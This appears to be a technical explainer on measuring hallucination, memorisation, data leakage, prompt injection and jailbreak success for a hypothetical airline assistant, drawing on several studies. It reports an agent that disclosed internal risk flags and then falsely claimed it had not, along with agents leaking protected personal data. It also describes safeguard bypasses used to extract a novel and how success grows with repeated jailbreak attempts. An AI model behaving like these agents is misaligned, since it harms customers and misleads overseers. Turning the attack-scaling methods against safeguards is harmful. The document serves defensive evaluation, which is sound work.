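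They call this prompt multiplicity, and measure it by the share of questions on which any two versions give different answers. Adding versions can raise this share but never lower it, because a question counts even if only one version gives a different answer. The models also scored low enough on Med-HALT that many of their answers were probably guesses. The 61% is therefore a poor guide to how often a current assistant would change its answer about baggage, but testers can use the same method to measure that.

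Whether an error is stable affects how to fix it. Most wrong answers stayed the same across versions on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, but most varied on Med-HALT. Ganesh and colleagues found that common automatic detectors, which look for signs of uncertainty, were better at telling stable answers from unstable ones than right answers from wrong ones. If the airline's help page gives an outdated allowance, the assistant may repeat it confidently however the customer asks. Such a detector would probably miss the error, and the airline has to correct the page.

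Looking up documents made answers more accurate overall but added another source of instability, because different wordings of a question retrieved different documents. For example, a system might find the right help page when a customer asks about a "pushchair" but the wrong one when the customer says "stroller".

The purpose of a request may also affect the hallucination rate. Dasu and colleagues found rates of 43% when the user claimed to be learning a programming language and 64% when the user wanted an example for internal documentation. The 95% interval for the difference is 8 to 34 percentage points. Each request appeared in only one of these settings, so some of the difference may come from the requests themselves. Across the whole test, the choice of request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of model explained only 15%.

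If the airline tests on a random sample of real conversations, its average failure rate already reflects how customers phrase things. If developers write the questions, the airline needs reworded versions, because developers tend to write in one style. It can also take a few hundred important questions, ask each in five wordings taken from real customers, and report both the average failure rate and the share of questions with at least one failure.

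### What developers report

OpenAI tested its August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna on three sets of prompts. One is representative of ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts, another contains conversations in which users had flagged errors, and the third contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions. Sol's factual error rate was roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three. OpenAI warns that the rates on these sets don't show how often errors occur in ordinary use. The airline also needs to know the old error rate to estimate how many errors a 60% cut would prevent. It would prevent errors in 12,000 conversations a month if the old rate were 10%, and in 1,200 if it were 1%.

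To measure hallucination in GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna, OpenAI used only conversations that users of earlier models had flagged. It checked whether the new reply contained any factual error and whether it repeated the one the user had reported. All three models did substantially better than their GPT-5.6 counterparts (GPT-5.6 Sol in Astra's case), especially at the fastest settings. Part of such a gain can come from how the prompts were chosen. If two equally good models each fail on 5% of questions, mostly different ones, the newer model will look much better on a set made from the older model's failures. How much this affects the GPT-6 results depends on which models the flagged conversations came from.

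Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5 does markedly better on hallucination than Sonnet 4.6. When it tested Claude Opus 5, it found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. These findings help a buyer choose between models, but the buyer still has to measure the hallucination rate on its own traffic.

Absolute rates on prompts that resemble real use are available for somewhat older models. According to Aigazine, an online magazine reporting on OpenAI's system card, 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its replies contained a major error. The same article gives 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking, while OpenAI's 2025 chart for that model gives 4.5% and 4.8%. The article's rate for claims is about a quarter of the chart's, and its rate for replies is about one and a half times as high, so the two tests must differ in their prompts,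 grading or model version, and neither gives a definitive hallucination rate for GPT-5.

OpenAI also monitors live traffic, and reported in its deployment simulation study that GPT-5.2 fabricated facts in about 0.27% of replies, roughly a twentieth of the 5.8% above. Fabrication is probably a narrower category than factual error, and many live requests don't call for facts.

| Test | Systems | Inputs | Result |
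|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 25 models, 2023 | Typical two-question English chats, few stories or code | 31.4% of replies |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 Thinking, 2025 | ChatGPT traffic with browsing | 4.5% of claims; 4.8% of replies (major errors) |
| Aigazine | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Prompts meant to resemble ChatGPT use | 0.8% of claims; 5.8% of replies (major errors) |
| Hagar and colleagues | Three tools, 2025 | Five queries about TikTok documents | 30% of replies |
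| Dasu and colleagues | 17 open models, 2023–2026 | Impossible programming requests | 54% of replies |

Current models almost certainly make fewer factual errors than those of 2023. We can't tell from the table how many times fewer, because the tests used different questions and definitions. For a fair comparison, current models would answer the AuthenHallu questions, and the same people would grade the old and new replies without knowing which were which.

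### Topics and severity

The hallucination rate in AuthenHallu averaged 31.4% but varied widely by topic. Replies about mathematics and number problems contained hallucinations 60% of the time, as did replies about dates and calendars. The 800 replies covered 24 topics, so each 60% figure probably rests on a few dozen replies and could easily be off by 15 points, but both are too far above the average to dismiss. An airline's customers often ask about fares and dates, so the developers should test these topics separately, even though newer models are much better at arithmetic.

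Improvement can also vary by type of prompt. In the tests by Dasu and colleagues, the overall hallucination rate was 77% for the smallest models and 40% for the largest. The rate fell from 84% to 32% on theoretical impossibilities, but only from 100% to 85% on requests for nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages. The package requests are the dangerous cases, because an attacker can register the invented name and fill the package with malicious code. GPT-5.6 Luna's improvement was also uneven, but it was largest on high-stakes prompts, with over 60% fewer errors, compared with about 30% fewer on the other two sets.

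Errors also differ in severity. Hagar and colleagues rated half of the errors they found as moderate and 14% as alarming. In one alarming case, ChatGPT presented the proposed TikTok ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, which the cited document never mentioned. The remaining errors were mild, such as a questionable detail added to a correct answer.

To combine topic and severity, let $W_h$ be a topic's share of traffic, $p_h$ its failure rate and $c_h$ the average cost of a failure. The expected cost per conversation is

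$$\sum_h W_h\,p_h\,c_h.$$

Suppose a refund error costs the airline $300, any other error costs $5, and a tenth of its 200,000 monthly conversations are about refunds.

| | Failure rate, refunds | Failure rate, other topics | Overall rate | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1% | 2% | 1.9% | $78,000 |
| Version B | 6% | 0.5% | 1.05% | $364,500 |

Version B makes slightly more than half as many errors as version A but costs nearly five times as much, so a team that compared only the overall error rates would release the wrong version. In practice the cost figures are rough guesses, but version A stays cheaper as long as a refund error costs more than 2.7 times as much as any other error.

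## Measuring data leakage

The airline's assistant can leak data from two sources. One is the model, which may have memorised names, phone numbers or whole passages from its training text. The other is the material the system reads while it works, such as the system prompt, retrieved files, emails and customers' bookings.

Leaks of memorised training text and leaks of data in use need separate rates because they are tested and fixed differently. To measure memorisation, a tester checks whether the model can reproduce text from its training data. To measure leaks of data in use, the tester gives the system realistic records and tools and tracks where the records go. Disconnecting an airline's assistant from the booking database stops it from disclosing bookings, but it can still recite a phone number from its training text. Similarly, preventing memorisation would not stop a connected assistant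 from emailing a passport number to the wrong person.

Most companies that buy access to a model never see its training data, so they can test only text that they suspect the developer used. But if the airline fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on its own text, including old support chats, it has a complete list of the customer details it added and can test each one.

### Completing a training text

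The standard memorisation test splits a piece of training text into a prefix and a suffix. The tester gives the model the prefix and checks whether it continues with the suffix word for word. Researchers often make each part 50 tokens long, where a token is a word or part of a word. If a support chat in the training data contains "You can reach Mrs Okafor on" and then a phone number, the text up to "on" is the prefix and the number is the suffix.

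Testers usually run this test with greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely next token. The output is then the same every time, so one run shows whether the model reproduces the text. Most products sample their answers instead, so a user who asks again may get the text even if the first answer didn't contain it. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) therefore measures how many tries it takes to extract the text.

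Let $p_z$ be the chance that one sampled answer reproduces the suffix of a text $z$. By the formula for repeated attempts, $n$ independent tries succeed at least once with probability $1-(1-p_z)^n$. The text is $(n,p)$-discoverably extractable if this probability is at least $p$. Rearranging gives $(1-p_z)^n \le 1-p$, and taking logarithms gives

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}.$$

The inequality changes direction in the last step because $\log(1-p_z)$ is negative. For $p_z$ = 0.1%, a 50% chance of extraction requires $\log 0.5/\log 0.999$, or 693 tries, and a 95% chance requires 2,995.

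| Chance in one try, $p_z$ | Tries for a 50% chance | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 16.2% | 4 | 17 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 6,932 | 29,956 |

The tester doesn't have to run the model thousands of times to find $p_z$. It is the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to each token of the suffix, given everything before it:

$$p_z=\prod_{t}\Pr(z_t \mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1}).$$

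One pass of the model over the text gives all of these probabilities. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 99%, $p_z$ is about 61%. At 90% per token it is only 0.5%, so a model can reproduce a long passage reliably only if it is almost certain of nearly every token. Hayes and colleagues checked this calculation by generating 1,000 answers for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results matched the formula. An outsider testing a commercial product often can't see the token probabilities and has to estimate $p_z$ by sampling.

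Hayes and colleagues deliberately recommend no particular $n$ or $p$, because a stock phrase and a card number call for different limits. One approach is to set $n$ to the number of tries an attacker could make, and to enforce it by limiting queries. Suppose the airline allows each user 100 tries a day. A phone number with $p_z$ = 0.1% then has a 9.5% chance of coming out on the first day and a 95% chance within 30 days, so the limit mostly delays the leak. But the attacker needs to know a suitable prefix and to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Recognising it is easy for phone and card numbers, because the attacker can try them.

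### What a single deterministic run misses

Greedy decoding can miss a text that the model reproduces often. In one example from Hayes and colleagues, Pythia 12B gave the highest probability to the correct token for the first 36 tokens of the suffix, but ranked the correct token second at the next step. Greedy decoding chose the top-ranked token and diverged from the text, so the test recorded no memorisation. When the model sampled its answers, it reproduced the whole suffix 16.2% of the time.

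One study compared greedy decoding with repeated sampling on 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, a public collection of a company's internal mail that was in the models' training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the passages from Pythia 2.8B, while repeated sampling extracted up to 9.04%. For the larger Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and up to 16.07%. Greedy decoding also ranked two models in the wrong order. It extracted more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, but sampling extracted more from GPT-Neo at every number of tries.

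However, the greedy test can overstate the risk from an attacker who prompts the model only a few times. If a passage counts as extractable only when the attacker has at least a 50% chance of getting it, the attacker must sample from Pythia 2.8B more than 17 times per passage to match the greedy rate of 1.3%.

An exact-match test also misses near copies, such as a paragraph reproduced with one comma missing. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, using 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model. They counted a passage as extractable by sampling if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing it in one try, and they allowed up to five token edits in a near match.

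| Test on the same passages | Exact match | Near match |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy run | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.1% per try | 1.42% | at least 2.57% |

The usual test, which runs greedy decoding once and counts only exact matches, found less than a quarter of the passages that the broadest test found. In an example from *The Great Gatsby*, an older Llama model had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact suffix and at least a 71.6% chance of producing text within five edits of it.

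Counting near matches takes a lot of computation because so many texts lie within five edits of the original. Estimating a chance of 0.1% reliably by sampling would take about 100,000 answers per passage. Cooper and colleagues instead extend 20 partial answers with their most likely next tokens at each step and keep the 20 most probable results. They then add up the exact probabilities of the finished answers that are close enough to the original. This method can miss some near matches but never counts a false one, so the total is a lower bound. The search takes about as much computation as sampling 20 answers.

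Allowing five edits makes sense for prose but not for identifiers. A phone number with different spacing is still a leak, but a number with one wrong digit usually belongs to somebody else. For personal data, the airline should remove spaces and punctuation and then require every character to match.

The tester also has to rule out lucky guesses. A model that guesses four-digit PINs at random has a 0.01% chance of hitting a given PIN on each try, so after 6,932 tries it would have an even chance of "extracting" one it had never seen. Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on 10,000 spam emails from outside the training data. They found that 0.3% of the emails had at least a 90% chance of being reproduced within half a million tries, compared with 4.4% of the Enron passages. Spam differs from office mail, so the comparison isn't perfect, but the gap is too large for guessing to explain most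 of the extraction. Cooper and colleagues used a closer match, Wikipedia text written after the model's training data ended, and found almost nothing extractable.

If the airline fine-tunes a model, it can add a control to the training data. Hayes and colleagues describe an earlier method that inserts a canary, a unique made-up string, and measures how highly the trained model ranks it among similar strings. The airline could add invented passengers with random phone numbers to its support chats and hold back an equally large set of random numbers for comparison. If the model ranks the numbers in its training data above those held back, it has memorised them, and it has probably memorised real ones too.

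### A whole novel and ordinary replies

Commercial products also reproduced long passages in 2025. In August and September that year, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues asked four models to continue well-known books (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). When simply asked, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers bypassed their safeguards. Claude then reproduced 95.8% of the novel, while GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, at 4.0%. These percentages count only long, nearly word-for-word passages, not scattered phrases.

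Most of their experiments recovered far less. They tried eleven books in copyright, and in most cases got 10% or less of the text. They chose mainly books that another model was known to have memorised heavily, and used different settings for each product. The results show that the products could reproduce most of a novel, but can't be used to estimate a rate for books in general or to rank the four models. The developers have since released newer models, which need their own tests.

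A famous novel is also an easy target because copies and quotations of it appear all over the web. Hayes and colleagues found that phone numbers were easier to extract the more often they occurred in the training data. A passenger's phone number that appeared once is probably much harder to extract than *Harry Potter*, but the airline would have to test its own model to know by how much.

*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2024) examines what models reproduce when nobody is trying to extract training data. The study gave models of that year 3,696 ordinary writing tasks, such as a tutorial or a travel blog post, and compared the answers with ten terabytes of web text. On average, 7% to 15% of a model's output consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared online. Fifty characters is about eight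 or nine words, and many of the matches were stock phrases. About 2.5% of answers contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000 characters.

Some overlap occurs by chance, so Aerni and colleagues also measured it in human writing for similar tasks. The median human text had no 50-character match, but the average overlap for human film reviews was over 7% because some reviewers had plagiarised. Models' news stories overlapped with the web nearly twice as much when they covered events from before the models' training data ended as when they covered later events. Memorisation therefore accounts for a good part of the overlap. The true overlap may be higher, because the web collection ended in March 2022 and contained no private text.

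These two studies measured different risks. A user who tried to extract a novel could obtain most of it, while roughly one ordinary answer in 10,000 contained a long paragraph of existing text. Both studies concern published writing, so neither result is a rate of privacy leaks. The airline could run the overlap check on its own traffic, but it would have to leave out matches with its help pages, which the assistant is supposed to quote.

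### Leaks during routine work

A model can leak data it is working with even if it hasn't memorised that data, and often without an attacker. In June 2026, Baek and colleagues, a joint team from the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes, reported tests of three unnamed agents on twelve ordinary jobs. Each institute built its own version of the test and ran every agent ten times on every job. A run counted as fully successful only if the agent did everything correctly and handled all the data properly. Between 15.0% and 58.3% of runs were fully successful, depending on the agent, the institute and the set of six jobs.

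In one task, a customer asks about a delayed laptop and presses the agent for the supplier's name and prices, which it must not reveal. In every one of Singapore's runs, two of the three agents handled the order correctly but broke at least one data-handling rule. A test of task success alone would have given both a perfect score. The third agent broke no rules.

An agent's account of its actions is also poor evidence. While handling a refund, one agent noted in its reasoning that it must not tell the customer about internal risk flags. It then listed the flags in its message to the customer and reported afterwards that it had not revealed them.

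The figures are less precise than sixty runs would normally give, because each set of sixty covers only six jobs. Even on the same jobs, the best agent was fully successful in 58.3% of Singapore's runs and 35.0% of Korea's. Its data handling was fully safe in 100% and 98.3% of those runs, respectively, so the gap came from how often it finished the work correctly. The airline should therefore expect its completion rate to depend heavily on how it builds the test environment.

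### Tasks written to invite leaks

AgentCIScope, a much larger test from October 2026, reports far higher leakage. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave twelve agents 936 office tasks involving applications such as email, calendars and shared documents. Each task comes with a list of protected facts and the people who must not receive them. In one task, a recruiting coordinator asks for an email telling a manager each job candidate's status. The files include a note about one candidate's criminal record, which the manager does not need to see. An agent running GPT-6 Astra included that information in the email.

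An agent here is a model together with a framework, the software that connects the model to its tools. The table covers seven of the twelve agents. A task counts as leaked if at least one protected fact reaches someone who should not have it.

| Model and framework | Tasks completed | Leaked in one run | Leaked in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
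| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 93.8% | 49.4% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These rates don't represent ordinary use, because Guo and colleagues selected tasks that led an agent to leak. They first had a language model rewrite plain instructions to tempt an agent to share too much, without asking for any protected fact. The recruiting coordinator's request, for example, became a request for a complete and precise email that used the source's own wording. They then ran every task on a separate agent, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, and kept only the tasks on which that agent leaked. The tested agents also never saw the list of protected facts. A company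 can state in its system prompt what must be protected, and its own test should include those instructions.

The results are more useful for comparing agents and kinds of data. All twelve agents completed at least 93.8% of the tasks, so the low-leakage agents did not avoid leaks by failing to do the work. Leakage also varied by framework. Claude Opus 5 leaked on 32.5% of tasks in one and 43.6% in another.

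Running each task five times, and counting it as a leak if any run leaked, raised the leakage rate by about 4 to 19 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least once on 46.0% of tasks. If every task had the same 32.5% chance of leaking and the runs were independent, the figure would have been $1-0.675^5$, or 86%. The agent therefore leaks repeatedly on some tasks and rarely or never on others. Developers can find most of the tasks that leak by running many tasks once, and should use repeated runs to find those that leak only occasionally.

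The twelve agents protected obvious secrets better than everyday details. Their average leakage rate was 17.1% for credit card details and 29.4% for US social security numbers, compared with 76.5% for booking details and 84.7% for personal preferences. Part of that gap may reflect disagreement about what is private. A person who reviewed a sample of the protected facts agreed with 94.3% of the labels, but thought it reasonable to tell hotel staff about some of a guest's preferences. Similarly, an airline's caterer needs to know about a passenger's nut allergy, but its car-hire partner does not. The airline has to decide who may receive each kind of data before it can count leaks.

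### Reading more than the task needs

An agent can leak a customer record only after reading it. If a passenger asks what time a flight leaves, the assistant could look up only the departure time, or it could fetch the whole booking, including the passport number and home address. Fetching the whole booking is not yet a leak if nobody else sees it, but it makes one possible, and a test that examines only outgoing messages would not detect the unnecessary access.

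In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten agents on 1,182 invented cases. The newest agents ran GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each case, they defined in advance the least data needed to complete the task and made sure the agent could obtain it without anything extra. The agents read sensitive data beyond that minimum in 6.8% to 52.0% of cases.

An instruction in the system prompt to avoid unnecessary data lowered the rate from 20.6% to 11.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 48.2% to 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A more dependable remedy is to change the tool so that it returns only the departure time in response to a question about departure times.

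After each task, the researchers also asked the agent a follow-up question about the sensitive information. Five of the ten agents disclosed it noticeably more often when the data contained a confidentiality warning. The researchers report that warnings often made disclosure worse, but the cases with warnings were different from those without and may have been harder. To measure a warning's effect, a tester should run the same cases with and without it.

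### Scoring completion and leakage together

Agents often look safe when they fail at their tasks, because they stop before they can leak anything. If the airline's assistant leaks data in 10% of the tasks it completes but crashes early in half of all tasks, its overall leakage rate is 5%. Fixing the crashes would double the overall rate to 10%, even though the rate among completed tasks stays the same.

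All ten agents in *PrivacyPeek* showed this pattern, reading unnecessary data more often in the tasks they completed than in all tasks together. The difference was usually small, but it could hide a large gap between completed and failed tasks. Qwen3-4B, for example, read unnecessary data in 10.6% of all tasks and 13.3% of those it completed. It completed 71.3% of tasks, so its rate in failed tasks must have been about 3.8%.

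A rate based only on completed tasks excludes leaks from runs that failed. For example, an agent may email a passport number to the wrong person and then crash. The tester should therefore report leaks over all runs as well as over completed ones, along with how often the agent reached a point where it could have leaked. In Korea's runs, Baek and colleagues marked 19.1% of one agent's safety checks on one set of tasks as not applicable, because the agent had never taken the step being checked.

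Model graders can also misjudge whether an agent protected sensitive data. In one task, an agent had to summarise a list of software issues and remove any sensitive details. It read only the titles, so it never saw those details. The model grader described this as an effective protective measure, but the human reviewer marked the check as not applicable because the agent had not shown that it could remove anything.

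Refusals cause the same problem in tests that involve deception. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents invented account details and sent them fake sign-in requests, each paired with a similar genuine one. When the user supplied the link and asked the agent to sign in, Claude Opus 4.8 gave account details to an unauthorised destination in 31.2% of the fake cases. When it was asked only to sort an inbox, that rate fell to 1.8%, but the share of genuine requests on which it submitted nothing rose from 6.6% to 88.3%.

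Balanced accuracy combines the two results by averaging the share of fake requests without a leak and the share of genuine requests that the agent acted on:

$$\frac{(100-31.2)+(100-6.6)}{2}=81.1\%, \qquad \frac{(100-1.8)+(100-88.3)}{2}\approx 54.9\%.$$

By this measure, the inbox agent was barely better than an agent that never submitted anything, which would score 50%. That seems too harsh, because nobody had asked it to sign in anywhere, and many users would want an assistant to leave a genuine sign-in request for them. Before counting inaction as an error, the airline has to decide what its assistant should do without being asked.

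The leakage rate also depends on what counts as a leak. The researchers count a sign-in at the correct address as a leak if the connection is unencrypted. Claude Opus 4.8 signed in on 90.6% of such cases when the user supplied the link. These cases make up an eighth of the fake cases, and without them the model's leakage rate would be about 23% instead of 31.2%.

An agent can leak less without completing fewer tasks. When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini the official web addresses and told it to compare them with the link, its leakage rate fell from 71.9% to 22.4%, and its completion rate for genuine requests rose by 23 percentage points. Agents found it harder to finish the job safely in a further test, where a fake message concerned a real task that they could complete through a trusted address. The best agent did so without leaking in 27.7% of cases, while Claude Opus 4.8 never leaked but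 never finished the task.

### Instructions hidden in documents

*CredLeakBench* uses fake requests that try to deceive an agent about who is asking for data. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker instead plants instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent reads. An agent that spots fake sign-in pages well may still follow planted instructions, so the airline needs a separate test for indirect prompt injection.

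A test of whether an agent leaks customer records should run in a closed copy of the system with invented records. The tester gives each record a unique marker, plants a hostile instruction in a document that the agent has to read, and searches everything the agent sends or writes for the markers. Each task also needs a run without the planted instruction. If the agent leaks a record in 8% of runs with the instruction and 6% without it, blocking hostile documents would prevent only a quarter of the leaks, because the rest would happen without the instruction. The tester should also record whether the agent finished the user's task, because an agent that stops working whenever it reads a strange document could have a low leak rate but would not be useful.

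The result is a leakage rate per hostile document. To estimate monthly leaks, the airline would also need to know how many such documents its assistant reads each month. If 20 of its 200,000 monthly conversations included a hostile document, and the attack succeeded 5% of the time, the airline should expect one leak a month. Both numbers are likely to change, because attackers who find an instruction that works will send it more often.

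## Measuring jailbreaks over repeated attempts

An attacker who gets a refusal can send the request again, reword it or open a new account, so a jailbreak rate is of little use without the number of attempts allowed. The airline's testers need to plot the share of harmful requests that succeed within 1, 10, 100 and more attempts.

### From one attempt to many

Take a set of $K$ harmful requests, and let $p_i$ be the chance that one attempt at request $i$ succeeds. ASR@1 is the average of these chances, or the share of requests that an attacker can expect to break with one attempt each. ASR@N, the share broken within $N$ independent attempts each, averages the formula for repeated attempts over all the requests:

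$$\text{ASR@}N=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right].$$

An attempt can repeat the same wording or use a new random variation, as long as the attacker doesn't use what they learn from one attempt to change the next one.

Testers don't need a separate experiment for each point on the curve. If a tester makes $n$ attempts at a request and $c$ of them succeed, the chance that a random selection of $N$ of those attempts contains at least one success is

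$$1-\binom{n-c}{N}\Big/\binom{n}{N}.$$

If two of 100 attempts at a request succeed, the estimated chance of at least one success is 2% in one attempt, 19% in ten and 75% in 50. Averaging these estimates over all requests gives the success rate for each number of attempts, but only up to $n$, the number made per request.

Testing each request only once can mislead developers about which attack is more successful over many attempts. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried 159 harmful requests on GPT-4.1-mini. An attack that makes random changes to the text had a lower ASR@1 than ADV-LLM, which relies on a specially trained model, but a higher success rate by the 15th attempt. By the 1,000th, it had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

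Nguyen and colleagues also found a reversal on the small open model Vicuna. Repeated rewording beat the layered science-fiction story by 32 percentage points when rewording could collect up to 25 answers per request and the story only one. When each could collect at most five, the story beat rewording by 50 points. But they also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole change. Attacks that collect the same number of answers can still differ in cost and time, because some use extra models or heavy computation to prepare each prompt. Testers should therefore report an attack's cost or time as well as the number of attempts.

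### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Making 1,000 attempts at each of 159 requests produces 159,000 answers to grade. Feng and colleagues developed a method called SABER that predicts the result from a tenth as many answers.

The tester first makes $n$ attempts at each request and counts the successes, $k_i$. Using $k_i/n$ as the true $p_i$ in the formula for ASR@N can miss requests that rarely succeed. A request with a true $p_i$ of 0.1% has a 90% chance of producing no successes in 100 attempts, and its estimated chance of being broken would then be zero for any number of attempts. But an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of breaking it.

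SABER avoids this by fitting a Beta distribution, which describes how a quantity between 0 and 1 varies, to the success probabilities of all the requests together. Its density is proportional to $p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}$, and an $\alpha$ below 1 means that many requests have a success probability close to zero. SABER finds the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that make the observed counts most likely. The fit accounts for chance in each count, so a request with no successes in 100 attempts can still have a small positive $p_i$.

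The last step is the extrapolation. Averaging $(1-p)^N$, the chance that a request survives $N$ attempts, over the Beta distribution gives the share of requests that remain unbroken:

$$1-\text{ASR@}N=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}\approx C\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and $C$ does not depend on $N$. The approximation holds when $N$ is large. It is a power law, meaning that each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the unbroken share by the same factor, $10^{-\alpha}$. Writing the same expression for $n$ attempts and dividing one by the other removes $C$:

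$$\text{ASR@}N\approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Suppose the airline's testers break 60% of their harmful requests within 100 attempts and estimate $\alpha$ at 0.4. The prediction for 1,000 attempts is

$$1-0.4\times 0.1^{0.4}=1-0.4\times 0.398\approx 84\%.$$

For 10,000 attempts, the attack success rate (ASR) is 94%. A Beta distribution that fits these figures has an ASR@1, the rate for a single attempt, of only about 3%, so the reported rate for the same assistant could be about 3% or 94% depending on the number of attempts.

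The success rate grows faster when $\alpha$ is larger. With $\alpha$ = 0.2 the prediction for 1,000 attempts would be 75%, and with $\alpha$ = 0.8 it would be 94%. One sentence in the paper states this backwards, but the formula is right. Feng and colleagues use the uncertainty in $\alpha$ to calculate a confidence interval for the prediction. If the standard error of $\alpha$ is 0.05, the airline's 84% has a 95% interval of 80% to 87%. That interval leaves out any uncertainty in the 60%. If the testers drew 159 requests at random from a larger population, the 60% could be off by nearly eight points either way, so the true uncertainty is wider.

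Rearranging the formula gives the number of attempts needed to break a chosen share of requests. For 95%, the airline's figures give $100\times(0.4/0.05)^{1/0.4}$, or about 18,000 attempts. This estimate is sensitive to $\alpha$. An $\alpha$ of 0.45 would lower it to about 10,000, and 0.35 would raise it to about 38,000.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on twelve combinations of three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two graders. They predicted ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request and compared the predictions with the results of the larger test. SABER was off by 1.66 percentage points on average, and the simple method by 12.04. SABER's average slightly understates its error on hard cases, because in three of the twelve combinations the attack broke more than 99% of requests, which left little room for the prediction to be off. In its worst prediction, SABER gave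 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%, while the simple method gave 67.0%.

The method also needs a reasonable number of requests. When the researchers fitted it to 80 of the 159, the average error rose from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and with 40 it rose to 2.9. That error is still modest, but the 40 were chosen at random from the same set. If the airline's developers chose 40 requests by hand, the method could produce a precise but incorrect curve.

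### Is the curve a power law?

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) argues that jailbreak success does not follow a power law in the number of attempts, $N$. Under a power law, the exponent $\alpha$ stays constant once $N$ is large. Biroli made up to 10,000 attempts at each of 400 harmful requests and found that the exponent kept rising, from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

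The disagreement is about how common extremely hard requests are. After many attempts only the hardest requests remain unbroken, so they determine the far end of the curve. A Beta distribution includes fairly many extremely hard requests, so the curve rises slowly. Biroli instead gives each request a "barrier", the negative logarithm of its success probability, and assumes that barriers follow a bell curve. This makes extremely hard requests rarer, and the share of requests still unbroken eventually falls faster than any power law.

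If a bell curve of barriers for the airline matches the Beta distribution in both height and slope at 100 attempts, the two differ elsewhere as follows.

| Attempts per request | Power law, $\alpha$ = 0.4 | Bell curve of barriers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 94% | 99% |

At 1,000 attempts, the choice of curve matters about as much as the uncertainty in $\alpha$. At 10,000, the power law predicts nearly five times as many unbroken requests as the other curve.

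Biroli fitted both models to the first 100 attempts and compared their predictions with the results up to 10,000. On two open Qwen language models, the new model's predictions of the unbroken share were typically off by a factor of 1.2, and the Beta fit's by factors of 1.7 and 1.9. The new model also did better when Biroli fitted it to half of the requests and predicted the other half, a test of whether its extra parameters had only helped it fit this particular set of requests. On one of the Qwen models, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts.

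Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan had already given a third account, reporting that the power law gives way to an exponential after enough attempts. Biroli attributes this to small test sets. Once an attack has broken every request but the hardest one, the unbroken share falls as $(1-p)^N$ for that single request, which is an exponential whatever the wider population of requests looks like. When Biroli used smaller random subsets of the 400 requests, the exponential began earlier, as this explanation predicts.

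The figures from Feng and colleagues show how hard it is to tell these accounts apart. The table follows their strongest attack on GPT-4.1-mini.

| Attempts | Requests still unbroken | Exponent since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16.35% | |
| 50 | 6.70% | 1.0 |
| 200 | 1.19% | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.03% | 2.3 |

The exponent also rises at first under a Beta distribution, before it levels off at $\alpha$, so the step from 1.0 to 1.2 is consistent with both accounts. The jump to 2.3 is very weak evidence for Biroli, because 1.19% of 159 requests is about two requests, too few to infer much about the shape of a population. SABER's prediction was too low in nine of the twelve combinations and too high in two. A rising exponent would produce this pattern, but most of the misses were small.

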